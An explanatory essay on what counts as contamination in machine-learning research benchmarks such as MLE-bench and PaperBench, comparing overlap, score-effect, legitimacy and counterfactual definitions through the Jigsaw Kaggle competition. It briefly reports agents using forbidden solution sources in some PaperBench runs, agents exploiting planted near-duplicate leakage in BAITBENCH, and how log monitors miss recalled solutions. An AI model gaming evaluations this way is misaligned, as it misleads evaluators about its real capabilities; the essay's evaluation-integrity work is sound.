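# What Counts as Contamination When Machine-Learning Research Tasks Reward Published Knowledge

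## What do machine-learning research benchmarks reward, and what do they forbid?

A machine-learning research benchmark is a set of tasks that tests whether an AI system can do the work of a machine-learning engineer or researcher, which includes preparing data, writing and debugging code, training models, running experiments and improving on the results. Some benchmarks reuse old data-science competitions, and others ask the system to replicate published papers. Reuse is convenient because the problems are already specified and human results are on record. But the answers, or long discussions of them, are also on public web pages, and language models are trained on such pages.

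The resulting problem is usually called contamination, which is prior exposure that makes a score an inaccurate measure of what the evaluation is meant to test. The idea is easy to apply to an arithmetic exam, because having seen the answer sheet is not part of knowing arithmetic. It is harder to apply to machine-learning work, because employers expect an engineer with a new classification problem to look up what worked on similar problems and adapt it.

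The scores matter outside the research literature too. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), both from OpenAI, propose their benchmarks as measures for the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to track how far models can do AI research on their own.

### How a model acquires knowledge and an agent uses it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the main phase of training, a program feeds the function text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code. At each point the function assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of these steps, the same weights encode grammar, facts, programming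 habits, general knowledge such as what a data table is, and, for some passages, something close to the original wording. They contain no index linking a piece of knowledge to the page it came from. In early trials, Chan and colleagues noticed that a base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of the data for "Titanic", a competition on the platform Kaggle, when prompted with the first few rows.

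An agent is a language model with tools that let it write code, run experiments and submit results on its own. A program called the scaffold gives the model the task. The model generates a command or script, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until time runs out or the agent stops. Run-time retrieval means looking something up during this loop, rather than using what the model learned in training.

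A scaffold, the code that people write around a model, can also contain knowledge. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which its developers built for Kaggle competitions, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. AIDE searches through a tree of candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model for a better one, while agents in the other two tended to quit early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE's developers had thus built a piece of Kaggle know-how, to keep working while time remains, into the scaffold.

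Engineers fit a predictor on a training set, which contains examples with their correct answers (labels), and measure its performance on a test set, whose labels the grader holds back. A hyperparameter is a setting that the engineer picks and the fitting process does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a network or the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the weights. A leaderboard ranks contestants by score. Kaggle competitions often have a public leaderboard, which teams watch as they work, and a private one, which decides the result.

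### Competition tasks: MLE-bench

In a Kaggle competition, an organiser publishes data and a metric, and teams compete to build the best predictor. To assemble MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished competitions, dropped those that community members had organised, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The subjects range from the degradation of mRNA vaccines to traces of ink in ancient scrolls. The researchers rated 15 as high in complexity, 38 as medium and 22 as low, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to any of those 22 in under two hours, excluding model training time.

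The agent has 24 hours to work in an isolated computing environment that contains the competition's description, its data and one GPU. It inspects the data, writes training code, trains one or more models and saves the best one's predictions for the test examples in a table. It can use a tool to check that the file's format is valid, but the tool gives no feedback on the quality of the predictions. Grading code then computes the competition's metric and ranks the score on the historical private leaderboard. The agent earns a medal if it meets Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on the number of entrants.

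| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

The benchmark's main score is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. When the benchmark came out, the best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, reached 16.9%; later agents win medals in most of the competitions. Medals depend only on how an attempt ranks against the entrants in a past competition. Originality doesn't count, so a standard method that beats nine tenths of the entrants in a large 2018 competition earns bronze.

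Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition closes. When it does, Chan and colleagues make a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and check that an example submission scores about the same on the old set and the new one. The new split supplies the missing labels but doesn't guard against memorization, because Kaggle had published the training data with its labels, and anyone could download them while the competition was still running. Chan and colleagues accept that a model may have trained on their test set.

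Their rules are these:

- A predictor separate from the agent must produce the submission. The agent may not write predictions into the file from its own knowledge of the world.
- The agent may not view other people's solutions online.
- A language model reads the agent's logs for three violations: a hand-written submission, a call to another language model for help, and an attempt to reach unauthorized resources.
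- A plagiarism detector, Dolos, compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition (a notebook is a shareable document of code and commentary). A similarity above 60% to any one of them means disqualification and further review.

Dolos first reduces each program to a sequence of code tokens, so renaming the variables does not hide a copy. It then fingerprints runs of 23 tokens and measures what fraction of the fingerprints two files share. The paper's main text calls for disqualification after a high score, but its appendix calls for a human check of the file. The difference did not matter for the medal-winning submissions, because Chan and colleagues found no plagiarism in them. The log reader flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as hand-written, but human reviewers judged every flag a false alarm.

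Chan and colleagues ask developers to disclose whether their agent had internet access and whether its prompts included partial or complete solutions to Kaggle competitions.

### Replication tasks: PaperBench

In PaperBench, an agent has to rebuild the experiments in a published paper from scratch. The benchmark uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where each was selected for a spotlight or oral presentation. The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the original authors clear up ambiguities. It submits a code repository with one script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs everything. Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, so they can tell real output from numbers that the agent typed in.

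Grading follows a rubric that the benchmark's developers wrote with an author of each paper. The rubric is a tree. At the top stands the replication of the paper as a whole; below it come major components, then smaller ones, down to single requirements that a submission either meets (1) or fails (0). A node with children $c$ of weight $w_c$ gets the weighted average of their scores:

$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, S(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

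The value at the top of the rubric is the replication score. Each of the 8,316 individual requirements across the 20 papers checks one of three things: whether the source code appears to implement something correctly, whether the script actually executed it, or whether the results agree with the paper's. A requirement can be as specific as having the code for a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward) rescale a reward to the range from 0 to 1 and sort it into 32 bins. The agent does not see the rubric during the attempt. A language model grades the submissions because an expert needs tens of hours for each one. The model reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

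The best agent in the main experiment, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. It averaged 35.4% on code requirements, 1.8% on execution requirements and 0.7% on requirements to match the paper's results. So nearly all its credit came from code that the judge rated correct, which is also where remembering the authors' repository would help most.

PaperBench is much more permissive about looking things up. The agent may browse the internet, except for sites on a blacklist specific to each paper, which covers the paper's original code repository and any other replication online. Starace and colleagues ban these sites because they want to measure whether an agent can write complex experiments from scratch, which is a different skill from running existing research code. They put no limit on time or computing power. They enforce the blacklist by searching the logs for the banned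 web addresses, reviewing the matches by hand and giving offending runs a score of zero. Of 646 runs, 10 had used forbidden material.

### Rules for conduct, and knowledge from training

Under MLE-bench's rules, an agent cheats if it opens a winner's solution to a Kaggle task in a browser during the test and follows it. An agent that writes the same approach from memory, because its model saw the page in training, breaks no rule, even though the two final programs could be nearly the same. Both benchmarks regulate what an agent does during the test, but they barely restrict what its model's weights already contain when the test begins.

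The "almost" refers to two of MLE-bench's rules. The ban on writing predictions by hand applies whatever the source of the labels, including memory. The plagiarism detector checks only the finished code, so it flags a notebook recited from memory as readily as a copied one. Both rules are narrow. The detector compares code with 50 notebooks, which may not include a winner's program published only on GitHub, and a fresh implementation of the winner's approach can share little code with the original. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect. They tested for memorization separately and found no systematic effect on GPT-4o's scores.

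PaperBench has even less protection against memorized solutions. Its monitor searches a log for web addresses, so it can't detect a model recalling a solution from training. Starace and colleagues argue instead that the papers were so recent that the models of early 2025 had most likely not absorbed solutions to them. They add that the papers' own repositories often cover only part of the work and lack the required script. That point still holds, but the argument from timing gets weaker with every model trained on data from after 2024.

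The imbalance exists partly because a developer can block a website with one line of configuration but has no comparably simple way to remove a page from a model's weights. Outside evaluators also seldom know whether the page was in the training data. And a blanket ban on using anything the model learned from Kaggle would remove much of the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

### The Jigsaw competition and six kinds of prior knowledge

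The Toxic Comment Classification Challenge ended on Kaggle in early 2018. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 159,571 for training and 153,164 for testing. For every comment, entrants had to estimate the probability of six labels, which a thread on the forum of the fast.ai programming course, *Kaggle NLP Competition*, gives as toxic, severe_toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity_hate. The metric was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one label it equals the chance that a randomly chosen comment with the label gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen comment without it:

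$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

The field was large and the scores were close. *Kaggle* (2018) is a retrospective by a team that finished in the top 1% of more than 4,500. *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, a slide deck by Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues, who also competed, reports that the winner scored 0.9885 on the private leaderboard. Their own score of 0.9858 put them in 1,074th place. In a field of that size, roughly the first 450 teams receive at least a bronze medal, so all the medal-winning scores were within 0.0027 of the top.

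The winner described the solution in a post on Kaggle's discussion board, and Mulyukov and colleagues took two techniques from it. Test-time augmentation means making several altered versions of each test comment and averaging the predictions for them; it raised the winner's score from 0.9877 to 0.9880. Pseudo-labelling means treating the model's own predictions on the unlabelled test comments as true labels and training again with these comments added; it raised the score to 0.9885. The account is second-hand, though its last figure agrees with the winner's final result. Gains of 0.0003 and 0.0005 could decide which medal a team received in this competition, though they would be trivial in most settings.

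MLE-bench includes Jigsaw among its low-complexity tasks. Chan and colleagues make an exception for it by grading on the original test set, because Kaggle released the test labels after the competition.

An agent that attempts the task today may run on a model whose training data contained a lot about it. At the extreme, the model could have memorized the test labels, and the agent would need no machine learning. The model could also have memorized the winning code, which doesn't contain the answers but would produce predictions about as good as the winner's. Or it could have memorized only the exact settings: the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the weight of each network in the final average. Finding those settings normally takes many trial runs, each of which uses up part of the 24 hours.

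Knowing the winner's main idea helps an agent less. An agent that remembers "train again on your own predictions for the test comments" still has to write the code, choose the settings and avoid reinforcing its own mistakes. Knowing only that a method worked helps even less. Mulyukov and colleagues gathered from the winner's post that neural networks did not much need feature engineering, the manual construction of informative inputs (such as the share of capital letters in a comment). An agent that knew this could skip a whole line of work without learning anything about how to build the network. This is indirect leakage, where leakage means information about the answer that reaches the solver but would not be available in the situation the test represents.

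All five are task-specific knowledge when they come from documents about this competition. General know-how helps on many tasks, whatever text it came from. Cross-validation, for example, is as useful for tasks involving X-rays or taxi fares as for those involving insults. In the ten-fold version, one trains on nine tenths of the training data, tests on the remaining tenth and rotates through all ten parts. A gold medallist in *Kaggle NLP Competition* credited this method, along with a variety of models and careful text cleaning. The team's own estimates agreed with the leaderboard to the fourth digit, so it could decide which models to combine without guessing.

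The two benchmarks treat these kinds of knowledge differently, partly because a replication task deliberately gives the agent information that it would have to find for itself in a competition task.

| Prior knowledge | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test labels | Agent may not write them into the submission | Nearest equivalent, the published results, is in the paper; the agent's code must regenerate them |
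| Winning code | Viewing it online banned; close copies of top notebooks flagged, even if recalled | Authors' repository and other replications blocked online; recall unchecked |
| Exact settings | Looking up solutions banned; recall unchecked | Largely supplied, in the paper and the addendum |
| Main idea | Looking up solutions banned; recall unchecked | Supplied |
| Bare fact that a method worked | Looking up solutions banned; recall unchecked | Supplied |
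| General know-how | Allowed | Allowed, and the agent may browse for more |

A single document can mix these kinds of knowledge. The winner's post contained the main idea, the news that it had worked, and advice that applies more widely. In *Kaggle NLP Competition*, a beginner asked whether to push predictions towards 0 or 1. Someone replied that AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so their scale makes no difference. The exchange is about Jigsaw, but the lesson holds for every competition that uses AUC. A developer who removed every page about Jigsaw from a model's training data would remove that lesson along with the test labels.

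## What does "contamination" mean, and why do the definitions disagree?

Suppose a model learned from that forum thread that AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, and an agent later used this fact on Jigsaw. Researchers would disagree about whether this is contamination because they define the word differently. Many define it by overlap and look for test material in the training data. Others define it by effect and check whether a score holds up on new problems. Researchers who studied leakage before large language models asked whether the solver had a legitimate claim to the information.

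### Overlap with the training data

The overlap definition is the simplest to state. If $B$ is the set of benchmark items and $T$ the set of training documents, the model is contaminated when

$$\exists\, b \in B,\ t \in T :\ t \sim b$$

where $t \sim b$ means that the document contains the item or something equivalent to it. The difficulty is in deciding what is equivalent. On a narrow reading, only the item's own text counts. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, also include paraphrases, translations and "derivative discussions", and they list blog posts and solution write-ups among the routes by which test material gets into training data. The winner's post on Jigsaw falls outside the narrow reading and inside theirs.

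They tried the idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They searched the web for each of 513 questions and flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences turned up in the results and the correct answer appeared there word for word. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. In a separate test, they hid a wrong answer option or one word of the question and asked six models to restore it. By that test, the average model had memorized 72.5% of the same questions. Both figures are uncertain, because search results are not training data and a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Still, the gap between 14% and 73% on the same questions suggests how much the result depends on the test an auditor picks.

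An exam question is a sentence or two with one right answer, so a search for matching text has a definite target. Jigsaw has no single right answer to search for, because a submission is a long table of probabilities, and many different tables, produced by many different programs, would earn a medal. A text search would find the competition's description or, for a PaperBench task, the paper, but the agent is given these anyway.

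The search would also find the discussion pages, which make the overlap definition hard to use. If they count as overlap, probably every competition in MLE-bench is contaminated, since Chan and colleagues accept that models may have trained on all of Kaggle's public material. Labeling all 75 tasks contaminated doesn't help an evaluator decide which scores to distrust. If the discussion pages don't count, a model that has memorized the winner's approach in detail is classed as uncontaminated.

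In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) see a similar problem for language models in general. Internet-scale training data contains examples of almost any task, so it is unclear how much overlap should count as contamination. They also point out that outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and that a developer can inflate a score without training on any test items, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that does best on the benchmark.

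### Effect on the score

They instead define contamination by its outcome. A model is contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated and the inflation doesn't carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause of the inflation.

Measuring this requires a second, similar test (the reference benchmark) and a group of other models (the reference models). The reference models are needed because the two tests may differ in difficulty. If the reference benchmark is harder, every model scores lower on it, and only a model whose score drops much further than those of the reference models is suspect.

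Let $S_D(M)$ be the score of model $M$ on the original benchmark $D$, and let $F_D(s)$ be the share of reference models that score $s$ or less on it. $S_{\text{ref}}$ and $F_{\text{ref}}$ are the same quantities for the reference benchmark. The method, also called ConStat, finds where $M$ ranks among the reference models on the reference benchmark and then reads off the score that a model of that rank gets on the original:

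$$H(s) = F_D^{-1}\big(F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)$$

The model is $\delta$-contaminated if its actual score beats this prediction by more than $\delta$:

$$S_D(M) - H\big(S_{\text{ref}}(M)\big) > \delta$$

In the paper's worked example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Going by the reference models, it should then score 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, 35 points more. In their experiments, Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models, fitted a smooth curve to their scores, and repeated the calculation on random resamples of models and questions to see whether the excess could be due to chance.

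The meaning of an excess score depends on the reference benchmark. If the reference rewords the original questions, an excess means that the model memorized the wording. If it contains new questions of the same type, an excess means that the model knows the original questions, perhaps well enough to answer them when reworded. The loosest comparison uses a different benchmark for the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues advise caution with it, because two benchmarks can differ in ways unrelated to memory. For example, Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 36 points more than expected on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, when MathQA was the reference. They suspect that the difference in format is responsible, since GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires an immediate choice between options.

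ConStat tested its method on models deliberately trained on half of a benchmark's questions, so that the other half would show the true inflation. The method caught 98% of these models when the reference benchmark consisted of new questions, and its estimates followed the true inflation closely ($r^2 = 0.94$). The paper then tested the three best models of their size on a popular public leaderboard and found their GSM8k scores about 9 points too high. Selection may explain this, since the leaderboard has thousands of entries and people who build new models by merging old ones often choose the settings that score best on the benchmark. Searching the training data for test questions could miss inflation of this kind.

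### How MLE-bench applies the effect definition

Chan and colleagues cite this definition in the MLE-bench paper and say they worry mainly that models inflate their scores by deriving solutions from public ones. But the two tests they ran are much weaker than ConStat.

In one experiment, MLE-bench rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions to remove the competition's name and every reference to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Like ConStat's comparison with reworded questions, this experiment detects only a dependence on wording. It may not do even that reliably, since a table with columns called severe_toxic and identity_hate would be easy to recognise whatever the description said.

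The other test measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition. Chan and colleagues took the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, and calculated the average probability the base model gave to each token. High probabilities suggest that the model saw the text in training. Familiarity did not correlate with the agent's score. This is evidence against a large effect, but it is crude, because competitions differ in difficulty and a plainly written page is easier to predict than an eccentric one.

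Neither test involved new competitions, so neither could show whether GPT-4o's performance generalizes, which is the core of the definition Chan and colleagues adopted. They acknowledge that a model could adopt winners' high-level strategies and then do worse on new tasks, and they make no promises about models later than GPT-4o.

A full ConStat analysis of MLE-bench would take a lot of compute. One pass through the 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU hours, so running 20 reference models once each on MLE-bench and on a reference benchmark of the same size would take 72,000 GPU hours. Someone would also have to find new competitions for the reference benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,000 new questions per benchmark, but a language model can't produce real measurements of how mRNA vaccines degrade.

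### Legitimate access to the information

Data miners faced a related problem long before language models. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target (whatever the model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". If $I$ is the information about the target that the solver has, and $L$ is the information it could properly have in the situation the test represents, there is leakage whenever $I \not\subseteq L$. The difficulty lies in deciding what belongs in $L$. The journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), does this by first making the goal of the modelling explicit.

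The journal version also mentions controversies over public contests, including the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, held on Kaggle. The winners titled their account "Link prediction by deanonymization" because they had recovered identities removed from the data. This resembles the later problem with Jigsaw, since the entrants gained an advantage from knowing something about a public dataset that the organizers had not meant them to use.

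Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, tie legitimacy to the claim a researcher wants to make. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from data collection, sampling or processing. The relationship inflates the model's score because it is absent from the population the claim is about. They compiled 22 earlier papers that found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies.

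One of those studies predicted whether patients had high blood pressure, partly from whether they took drugs for it. A model would not have that information about a new patient, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial. Another study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of tissue, but the same patients appeared in the training and test sets. If the claim had been about new images of patients already in the training set, the same split would have been acceptable. Whether there is a leak therefore depends on what the researcher claims as well as on the data.

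Kapoor and Narayanan exclude modelling contests, partly because an impartial organiser holds the test set and no entrant sees it before the contest ends. That safeguard doesn't protect against contamination when an agent enters the 2018 Jigsaw contest today, because the contest has already ended. Also, unlike the agent, an evaluator who reports its medals as evidence that language models can do machine-learning engineering is making a claim based on a model's performance, which is the activity Kapoor and Narayanan set out to examine.

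Statistics alone cannot determine which inputs a model may legitimately use. Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to specify which inputs are suitable and to defend the choice with knowledge of the field. PaperBench's blacklist meets the first of these requests for run-time retrieval by listing sources that agents may not use.

### The six kinds of knowledge under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the kinds of prior knowledge from the Jigsaw example. Its entries use "overlap" in Reddy and Karmakar's wide sense and depend on the assumption that the score should indicate how well the agent would do on a new problem.

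| Prior knowledge | Contamination by overlap? | Contamination by effect? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels | Yes | Yes; useless on any other test set | No; they are the target itself |
| Winning code | Yes | Largely; it fits one dataset, though parts transfer | No; nobody has it for a new problem |
| Exact settings | Yes | Yes, if they suit only this dataset | No, but a replication task supplies most of them |
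| Main idea | Yes | Only if it doesn't help on similar problems | Depends on whether an engineer could have met it elsewhere |
| Bare fact that a method worked | Yes | Probably, but the gain is small and hard to measure | No; on a new problem nobody knows yet |
| General know-how | Only if the model learned it from a text about the task | No | Yes |

Everyone agrees about the test labels. The disagreements begin with knowledge that is less specific, or that the agent fails to use.

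A model that has read the winner's post may still gain nothing from it, in which case it is contaminated under the overlap definition but not under the effect definition. This can easily happen, because a good idea wins no medal if the program crashes, and GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold produced a valid submission in only 54.9% of its attempts. GPT-4o on MLE-bench may be a real case, since it had probably read a good deal about the competitions and Chan and colleagues found no benefit. Kaufman and colleagues would presumably call the model contaminated, because their definition covers any introduction of improper information, whether or not it is useful.

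Now suppose the model learned pseudo-labelling from the winner's post and uses it in every competition where it applies. There is still overlap, but if the technique raises the model's scores on new competitions as well, ConStat should not detect contamination. That seems right, since engineers also learn techniques from one problem and apply them to the next.

The answer depends on the reference benchmark. Pseudo-labelling, as the Jigsaw winner used it, requires all the test comments in advance. A Kaggle contest provides them, but a company that has to classify each comment as soon as a user posts it doesn't have them. The model's contest score therefore looks inflated if the reference benchmark consists of live systems, but not if it consists of other contests. Whoever chooses the benchmark has to decide what situation the score represents, which is the judgment Kapoor and Narayanan ask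 for. ConStat can measure the inflation only after someone has made that decision.

The definitions also disagree when all models have read the same pages. ConStat compares a model with other models, so if the reference models are contaminated too, it detects only the excess over their level. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that one can test the reference models against each other and drop the suspicious ones, and that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. This reply is less convincing for MLE-bench, because its medals compare agents with people. If every leading model gained equally from Kaggle's discussion boards, ConStat would report no contamination, yet every medal rate would be too high for a fair comparison with entrants who competed before the winners had posted anything. A legitimacy test would detect this, because it doesn't depend on how other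 models perform.

### How papers from 2026 use the word

General research on language models still mostly uses "contamination" to mean overlap with training data. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) look for datasets that a model saw in training by putting examples from a dataset into the prompt and measuring whether the model becomes more confident about the rest. The examples usually raise confidence on an unfamiliar dataset, but they can lower it on a memorized one because they disrupt recall. The method estimates what the model has seen but doesn't measure how much that exposure raised its score.

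Researchers who study agents use the word more loosely. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) describe contamination as training on the test set in the context of benchmark evaluation. But they also use the word for a trap in one of their own tasks that is unrelated to the language model's own training data. The agent receives a table of numbers and has to predict a target value for each row. Every row in the public test set has near-copies in the task's training set with exactly the same target, so the agent can look up the answer instead of learning the real pattern. Copying raises the public score but fails on a hidden test set, from which Prasad and colleagues removed the duplicates. Language-model judges decided that agents had exploited the duplicates in 72.5% of runs on this task.

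A model that had never read anything about the task could fall into the same trap. The trap is leakage in the sense of Kaufman and colleagues, and Prasad and colleagues call it "near-duplicate leakage" elsewhere in their paper. They measure it by the gap between a public score and a score on fresh data, which is closer to ConStat's method but without the reference models. They don't need reference models because they generated both test sets and know that the duplicates are the only planted difference.

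Some work on research agents is concerned with a different risk, that a result claimed as a discovery has already been published. Earlier publication undermines the claim even if the model never read it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out parts of the research process, records seven features of each system, such as its degree of autonomy, the code and data its developers released, and whether they disclosed how they selected their results. The seven don't include whether the underlying model had already been exposed to the test tasks. The closest feature is whether the developers report any method for checking that a result is new, which they do for only 38% of the 24 working systems.

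## Can contamination be defined by what a model would have scored without certain documents?

ConStat compares a model with other models, so it misses any advantage they all share. An evaluator could avoid this problem by retraining the model without the suspect documents and measuring how far its score falls. The retrained model's score is the counterfactual score, or what the model would have scored without those documents.

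### From memorized examples to research tasks

The method comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020), which measures how far an image classifier has memorized a single training image. The measure is the probability that the classifier predicts the image's given label after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training on everything except that image. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero because the other cat photographs teach the same label, but a mislabeled photograph scores high because nothing else in the data teaches the classifier that mistake.

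Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to text:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a document, $S$ is a random subset of the available text, and $A(S)$ is the model that the training procedure $A$ produces from $S$. $M(A(S), x)$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that this model predicts correctly. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the choice of subset and over randomness in training, such as the starting weights. The first average covers subsets that contain $x$, and the second covers those that don't.

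For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models (about 112 million weights), each on a random quarter of some two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-options report written from a common template scored 0.04. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses almost the same definition.

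A benchmark evaluator cares less about whether a model can recite a write-up than about whether the write-up raises a score. Zhang and colleagues have a version for this too, called counterfactual influence, which measures how much training on one text improves predictions on another. Replacing the second text with a research task, and the single document with a set of them, gives

$$\Delta_t(D) = \mathbb{E}\big[M_t(A(S))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M_t(A(S \setminus D))\big]$$

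Here $S$ is the whole training corpus, $D$ is the set of suspect documents (in ConStat's formula it was a benchmark), and $S \setminus D$ is the corpus without them. $M_t$ is the score on task $t$ of an agent running on the trained model, with the scaffold and time limit held fixed. The averages are taken over randomness in training and in the agent's attempts. The second term is the counterfactual score, and $\Delta_t(D)$ is the number of points the documents added to the score.

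Earlier definitions disagreed about a model that has read the Jigsaw winner's post but gains nothing from it. Under this definition, that model has $\Delta_t(D) = 0$.

### A test for specific effects

A score isn't contaminated just because certain documents raised it. Gradient boosting, for example, is a standard method for data in tables. It builds a predictor from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors the previous ones left. A model would probably have done worse in a competition to predict taxi fares if its training corpus had contained no texts on boosting. But nobody would conclude that its original score was misleading, because it learned part of the job from those texts.

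The two cases differ in how widely the benefit spreads. A second step can measure this by subtracting the average effect of the same documents on a set $C$ of comparable tasks:

$$\text{excess}_t(D) = \Delta_t(D) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \Delta_c(D)$$

The numbers in the following table are invented. They give an agent's score as the percentage of human entrants it beats.

| Documents removed | Fall on the taxi-fare competition | Average fall on comparable tasks | Excess |
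|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ups of the taxi-fare competition | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| All texts on gradient boosting | 30 | 29 | 1 |

Boosting texts raise the score twice as much as the write-ups do, but they help almost as much on the other tasks. The write-ups help little on other tasks, so most of their 15 points would be missing if the agent faced a new problem, and the score is supposed to represent performance on new problems.

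The choice of comparable tasks matters as much here as the choice of reference benchmark does in ConStat. Suppose $D$ contains the write-ups of all 75 MLE-bench competitions, and each write-up helps only with its own competition. Removing them might lower the score on every task by 15 points. If we compared each competition with the other 74, the excess would be zero, even though every lost point came from task-specific knowledge. The comparison tasks must therefore have no write-ups in $D$, as with competitions that ended after the model's training.

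Differences in scale between contests can also produce a false excess. An agent that loses a generally useful technique could drop hundreds of places in a contest with scores as close as Jigsaw's, but only a few in one where scores are more spread out.

A real excess isn't always illegitimate either. Feldman and Zhang found that memorizing rare examples helps a classifier with rare cases. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they identified 1,462 test images that were strongly influenced by at least one memorized training image, including 1,298 that were influenced by only one. Removing the most memorized 32% of the training images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%. The same could happen with one of MLE-bench's more unusual tasks, finding traces of ink in ancient scrolls. If only one document explains how to do this, it will have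 a large effect on the scroll task and none on predicting taxi fares, but it would also help with other scrolls. The excess would be misleading unless the comparable tasks included another scroll.

### Duplicates and derived texts

Suppose two blog posts explain the same winning trick. Removing either one doesn't change the model's score, because the model learns the trick from the other, so each post appears to have no effect. But removing both lowers the score by 15 points. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in their news collection, where about 38,000 of two million articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among those articles, the ones with more copies tended to have lower memorization scores (a correlation of −0.39). This is because each other copy had a one-in-four chance of being in a model's training subset, so a model trained without an article that had ten other copies still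 saw at least one of them about 94% of the time.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can divide the credit by averaging a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If two identical posts are worth 15 points together, each gets 7.5. Feldman and Zhang note that their estimate comes close to this value when the random subsets contain half the data. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a score is inflated doesn't need to divide the credit and can put both posts in $D$.

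Finding all the copies is harder. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete when given the first half. They then deleted these passages from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches, the new models still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. When they also deleted text that partly overlapped, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the passages that the new models could still complete were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. Others had near-duplicates or fragments elsewhere in the corpus.

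Other entrants adapt a competition write-up's code in their notebooks, teachers put its main trick into courses, and later winners cite it. Some of these texts share no long run of words with the original, so a text filter would miss them. But if $D$ includes them all, it starts to include general know-how. A set of everything from which a model could learn the Jigsaw winner's approach would contain every explanation of pseudo-labelling, and removing it would lower scores on many other tasks.

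$D$ probably has no correct boundary, but an evaluator can report results for several. The first set might contain only the winner's post and code, the second would add notebooks and discussions about the competition, and the third would add all texts on the techniques used. If the excess is already 13 points with the first set and hardly grows with the others, the winner's own documents account for nearly all of it. If the score falls only when the third set is excluded, the agent was relying on techniques that it could have learned without reading about this competition.

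### Replacement text and the cost of retraining

Removing documents also shrinks the corpus, so the evaluator has to decide what, if anything, to put in their place. For a few write-ups among trillions of tokens, the amount of replacement text hardly matters, but the kind of text can. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of a model's training text with synthetic school mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. If an evaluator replaced one competition's write-ups with another's, the model might learn the same general lessons from the new text, which would hide part of the drop in its score. If the replacement text were unrelated, the drop would also include the effect of losing whatever general lessons the write-ups contained.

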